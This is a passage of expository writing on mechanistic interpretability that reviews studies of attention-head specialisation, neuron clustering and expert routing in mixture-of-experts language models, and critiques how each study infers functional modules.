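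A researcher can also start with a part and ask which tokens need it. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, did this for a two-layer transformer with 16 heads and no MLPs. They replaced each head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most in a sample of 100,000 texts. A program then tried to match each token to one of four patterns, in this order:

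- an induction pattern, where a sequence from earlier in the text repeats
- a bracket pattern, which includes quotation marks and pairs such as "neither" and "nor"
- a common phrase with gaps
- a common phrase without gaps

Wang and colleagues used a program to label each head with the pattern that explained the most tokens, and they also read examples themselves. Bracket patterns explained 98% of the tokens for one second-layer head, but only 23.4% for a first-layer head with the same label.

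These two heads show why tokens and parts of the model need to be grouped separately. Removing either head harms many of the same tokens, but the heads are in different layers and appear to do different jobs. Further interventions suggested that the first-layer head, together with others in its layer, passes on information that the second-layer head uses to match nested brackets. A group of tokens can therefore depend on several parts working in sequence. The first-layer head's role also changed during training, as it had earlier affected a different set of phrases.

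One of the two induction heads matters more for patterns with punctuation and special characters, which are common in code, and the other matters more for patterns in ordinary text. This resembles a crossed pattern, but selecting the 1,000 tokens most affected by removing each head does not produce the full table, because it leaves out how much removing other heads affects the same tokens. Tokens that are easily affected by removing any head could therefore appear on several lists.

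Wang and colleagues used k-means to cluster attention heads rather than token vectors. They tracked an estimate of each head's complexity throughout training, then clustered the resulting curves. Heads with the same label mostly had similar curves, which is evidence that heads with different roles develop differently.

### Training that exposes specialised heads

If backup parts hide modules, a model with less backup should show them more clearly. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, tried to build one. During ordinary training, only the final prediction counts, so several layers can learn to do the same work. Kerce trained a six-layer model to predict the next token after every layer:

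loss = final-layer loss + 0.1 × (weighted sum of the earlier layers' losses)

A control model had the same design but was trained only on the final loss. Both models kept a fixed copy of each token's starting vector separate from the information that later layers add, so the control was not an ordinary transformer either.

Kerce then switched off selected heads in the last layer and measured the probability of the correct answer. In the model with extra supervision, removing two "entity" heads lowered this probability by 2.7% on capitalisation and by 0.2% on matching a pronoun's gender. Removing two "anchor" heads lowered it by 2.0% on gender and had little effect on capitalisation. In the control, removing the entity heads lowered it by 0.7% on capitalisation and 3.3% on gender.

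The first model's results form a crossed pattern, but they come from only 8 capitalisation examples and 16 gender examples. Kerce also gives two very different figures for the effect of the entity heads on capitalisation, 2.7% and 11.4%. The 3.3% fall in the control is larger than either main effect in the supervised model's crossed pattern, which fits poorly with the idea that the control absorbs all damage.

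A larger test used 50 sentences in which the model needs general knowledge to work out what a pronoun refers to. In the supervised model, removing the entity heads raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 1.15%, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The effect varied much more from sentence to sentence than in the control, with a standard deviation of 6.32% compared with 0.63%. This wider spread shows that individual predictions depended more on these heads in the supervised model, but not that different kinds of sentence depended on different heads.

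Kerce compared two clusterings of tokens. The first used the last layer's raw activations and grouped tokens by type, such as punctuation, function words and verbs. The second used 163 measures of processing, including the layer at which the prediction settled, each head's peak attention and how widely its attention was spread. The two clusterings agreed about as much as expected by chance (ARI = 0.008). At least in this small model, tokens with similar last-layer activations did not tend to be processed similarly by these measures.

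Two arbitrary clusterings would also have an ARI near zero, so the low score does not show that the second clustering is the better guide to modules. The ablation tests used tasks rather than either set of clusters. Measuring the loss on each cluster in both sets after removing each head would have shown which clustering better predicts the effect of removing a head.

### Clustering neurons

Researchers can also look for modules by clustering the neurons themselves. The result depends on how they measure similarity between neurons. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared two kinds of similarity measure in 249 small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. One is based on how neurons respond to inputs, and the other on how they affect the output.

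Measures of the same kind generally agreed on the groups, but the two kinds agreed little with each other. Training increased this agreement only slightly compared with 500 untrained networks. Much of the grouping by effect on the output was also present before training.

A high modularity score could also reflect redundancy more than a division of labour. Scores rose most with dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off. Dropout made the neurons within a group behave almost identically, perhaps so that one could replace another, and such groups score well as clusters.

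These networks are tiny and process images, but the result is relevant to language models because clustering token vectors also relies on how the model responds to its input. If grouping neurons by their responses does not recover their effects on the output, grouping tokens by their activations is unlikely to recover such effects reliably.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped neurons and texts at the same time. They built a table from Qwen2.5 models with a row for each neuron and a column for each text. Each entry is the neuron's average activity over the text's tokens, adjusted so that neurons are comparable. Their algorithm divides the neurons and the texts into K groups each, pairs them up, and maximises

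(average activity in the matched blocks) × (balance of block sizes)

The method moves one neuron or text at a time to whichever group increases this product most, and stops when no move increases it further. In Qwen2.5-7B with K = 10, the average activity of neurons on their matched texts was 0.702, compared with 0.639 for k-means. The groups had recognisable themes, such as programming, mathematics and writing. A classifier that used only the average activity of the ten neuron groups identified a text's category with 75% accuracy, compared with 71% for the k-means groups.

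The team presents a map with high activity where neuron and text groups match and low activity elsewhere as evidence of separate modules, but the algorithm searches for that pattern and can produce it from random data. For example, if we fill a table of two neurons and two texts with random numbers from a standard normal distribution, then choose the pairing with more activity, the matched entries average 0.40 and the others −0.40. Averaging over thousands of neurons reduces this effect, but searching through many more groupings increases it. Running the algorithm on a shuffled table would show how much of the pattern comes from the search alone.

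The method also assigns every neuron to exactly one group, so it can't show that most neurons are shared. Armstrong and colleagues, who measured selectivity directly, found no neuron with more than 60% of its activity in one academic subject. And since each column averages over a whole text, the method can't distinguish contexts within it. The accuracy figures are good evidence that the neuron groups carry information about a text's category. To show that the groups are functional modules, researchers would need to remove one group and find that the model's performance drops most on that group's own texts.

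### Mixture-of-experts models

In many of the largest current models, different tokens use different weights by design. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the MLP with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores every expert, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by score. All tokens still share the attention heads.

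The router uses the same vectors that researchers cluster, apart from rescaling. It multiplies each token's vector by a matrix to get a score for each expert, as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. As with the model's next-token scores, similar vectors therefore get similar scores, but very different vectors can too if the matrix shrinks the difference between them. The team found both patterns in five models.

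Suppose vectors have two coordinates, and the router gives expert 1 a score equal to the first coordinate and expert 2 the negative of that score. The vectors (3, 10) and (3, −10) are 20 units apart, but both go to expert 1. The vectors (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0) are only 0.2 apart but go to different experts, because they lie on opposite sides of the router's boundary. K-means doesn't use that boundary when it forms clusters.

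Members of a compact cluster will often share experts simply because their vectors are similar, so this sharing is little evidence for a module. Comparing different clusters is more informative, because the distance between their centroids does not determine whether they use different experts.

*Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) directly measures how well clusters match experts. It clusters tokens using vectors from a separate model, records each token's top expert, and calculates the normalised mutual information between clusters and experts, minus the value for shuffled experts. The result was 0.14 for the paper's own router and 0.08, 0.06 and 0.0006 for three others. Since 1 would be a perfect match, these links are weak at best, and they depend heavily on the router's design. Clusters of the MoE model's own vectors might match its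 experts better.

### What the routing follows

Earlier work on the OpenMoE model concluded that routing depends on the token, not its context. Newer results suggest that this is mainly true of early layers. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) reports that token identity dominates routing in the input layers but not in the middle ones. In GPT-OSS-20B, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that "apple" in everyday text and "apple" in code shared many experts in the first layer but fewer in later layers. Token vectors similarly depend less on token identity in later layers.

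*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) follows tokens through all 48 MoE layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. It plots 500 routes for the colon token in Python type annotations, before an explanation or list, and in times of day. The routes differ visibly across these three roles, but the choice of expert at any single layer reveals little. This is good evidence that context affects which weights process a token, though visibly different routes can still share many experts.

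The link with broad topics is weaker. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied three models on MMLU questions and found that a small group of experts received most of the routing weight in every subject. These experts seemed to handle sentence structure and the framework of reasoning, while less-used experts handled subject-specific knowledge. Removing the common experts would probably harm performance on every subject, so if removing different experts harmed different subjects, that pattern would have to come from the less-used ones.

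Each expert is also used in many kinds of context. *RouterInterp* (2026) finds SAE features that predict when the router will choose an expert, then groups similar features. An expert's features formed an average of 10.8 groups in a late layer of OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in a late layer of GPT-OSS-20B, rather than the single group expected if each expert handled one subject. The features for an expert were still more closely related than a random set would be.

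It also matters when researchers measure expert use. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* describes deep layers where the model uses nearly the same experts for unrelated prompts while processing them, but different experts once it starts generating text. A researcher who clusters only prompt tokens could miss this difference.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives two reasons why studies of topics and experts conflict. First, most studies count how often the router picks each expert on a labelled collection of texts, but the router chooses experts separately for each token, and a collection of mathematics problems contains many tokens of ordinary storytelling. Second, the router can select an expert that contributes very little to the layer's output. The paper instead trains an SAE on that output and calculates each expert's share of every active feature. By this measure, experts have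 narrow, recognisable specialities.

### Experts for narrow tasks

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, reached a similar conclusion by labelling whole experts. They measured an expert's activity by the length of its output vector multiplied by the router's weight, to avoid counting experts that the router selects but that do little. A language model wrote a label for each expert from its 20 most active passages, and a second model used the label to pick out new passages where the expert was active. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

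Some experts handled a subject, such as patents and legal documents. More often they handled a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, continuing chemical names, or completing phrases after "and". Herbst and colleagues therefore describe experts as specialists in fine-grained tasks, not in broad domains or single tokens.

To check this against the model's output, they wrote 20 sentences for each of 30 experts in OLMoE-1B-7B. For each sentence, the expert's label implied that it should promote a certain word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word's score. On sentences written for other experts, the router did not select the expert in 80% of cases.

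Their second argument applies k-means to the vectors the model uses to score its vocabulary, not to token representations. They divided the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 groups and measured how far the words that each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 groups than with 10, and they take this as evidence of narrow specialisation. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because splitting groups into smaller ones can never lower the measure they used. The labels and the test sentences are stronger evidence.

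The test sentences show how much an expert contributes to the output, but not what happens without it. A researcher can remove an expert in two ways. If they set its output to zero, the token loses that contribution. If they bar the router from choosing it, the router sends the token to its next-ranked expert, which may compute nearly the same thing. When the first method changes the results for a cluster but the second doesn't, the cluster uses that expert but the model can replace it. Running both tests on every expert would show which clusters depend on particular experts rather than just using them.
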